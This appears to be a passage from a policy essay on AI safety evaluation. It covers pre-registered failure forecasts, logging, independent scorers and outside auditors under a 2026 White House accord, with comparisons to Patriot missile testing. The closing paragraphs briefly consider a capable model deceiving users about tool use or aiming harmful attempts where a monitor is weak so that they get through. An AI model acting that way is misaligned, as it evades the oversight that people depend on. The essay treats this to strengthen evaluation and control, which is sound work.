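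**Developers should publish predictions and check them.** A useful prediction is specific enough to be wrong, such as "fewer than five cases of deception about tool use per 100,000 replies in the first month". OpenAI researchers have shown that this is possible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they locked in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could look at data from its use, then published the results, including the bad misses. No developer appears to publish such forecasts routinely before release. Any scheme that required them would have to penalise forecasts that are too high as well as too low, or companies would predict plenty of failures so that their results looked good by comparison.

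**Arranging records before release.** The Patriot had no built-in recorder, so analysts spent years arguing over television film. AI developers already store many conversations, so this is technically the easiest of the four practices. But privacy rules and contracts keep outsiders from seeing most of the data, and developers may receive no records from models that people run on their own computers. A developer could at least decide in advance which actions to log and let an outside body examine a sample under strict conditions.

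Developers should fix their criteria before testing, as they do for dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies specify abilities that would create intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and then test whether a model has them. This prevents a company from deciding after the test that the ability was harmless, but it does not define what counts as a safeguard failure once the model is in use. Kaur proposes that developers register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision rules before testing, then report the exact number of trials and failures in each category.

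**Scorers should not depend on the developer.** METR and UK AISI already test or review some models, but developers decide how much these evaluators can see. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can choose whether to take part, Newsday reported. Congress gave the Pentagon's test director much stronger powers over weapons, including the right to reject a test plan, and no AI evaluator in the United States has comparable powers.

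### The outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, the six signatories of the White House's September accord on AI (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to set up a safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

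The dates are an improvement on the accord itself, which had none, but the commitments are still voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is a deadline for companies to hire auditors but none for the auditors to finish their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

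According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to subjects where it expects to do well. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them. The gaps are still real, and the Patriot's history shows why they matter. Raytheon helped the Army score the missile it had built, and outsiders could not easily challenge the scores because they could not see them.

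Of the four practices, the auditors would contribute mainly to independent scoring, and how much will depend on their contracts. An auditor could confirm that a company follows all its procedures without checking whether its tests predicted how its models behaved after release. The companies could correct this without new legislation by giving the auditor their pre-release forecasts and the records from the models' use, and letting it publish a comparison of the two.

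### The case that evaluations and monitoring are enough for now

One can accept all these weaknesses and still reasonably think present models are safe enough to release. Evaluations are rarely the only protection, because developers also monitor use, block some requests and can withdraw a model from their servers, whereas nobody can recall a missile once it is fired. Most failures are mistakes that someone can notice and correct. Even today's public test sets are large enough to detect common failures. If a model fails on average once in 100 prompts, a test of 299 independent prompts has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure, and Kaur found that seven of the eight test sets had more than 299 prompts.

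The rule of three also leaves out all evidence except the test results. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe will not cause one however often it is used, and establishing this does not require 58 million tests. METR's reasoning was similar when it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. Delay also deprives people of a useful model while the tests continue, and Kaur's framework lets a developer weigh that loss against the risk of release. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing, about 900 clean tests justify release when the feared failure rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

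This case is convincing for ordinary failures, but for catastrophic ones it depends heavily on the limits of the models' abilities, and that support weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic has already released a stronger model than the ones METR reviewed.

The case also depends on monitoring, and it is easy to overestimate how much monitoring helps. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 uses and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a million uses will produce about 100 attempts, and about one will get through. But a capable model might make its attempts mainly in situations that the monitor handles badly, in which case most of the 100 could get through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that if failures can depend on each other without limit, testing the parts separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system.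 Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model and monitor together, with people or other models trying to get past both. If a harmful act can't be undone, the monitor also has to stop it before it happens, because a record of the act will help only with the next model.
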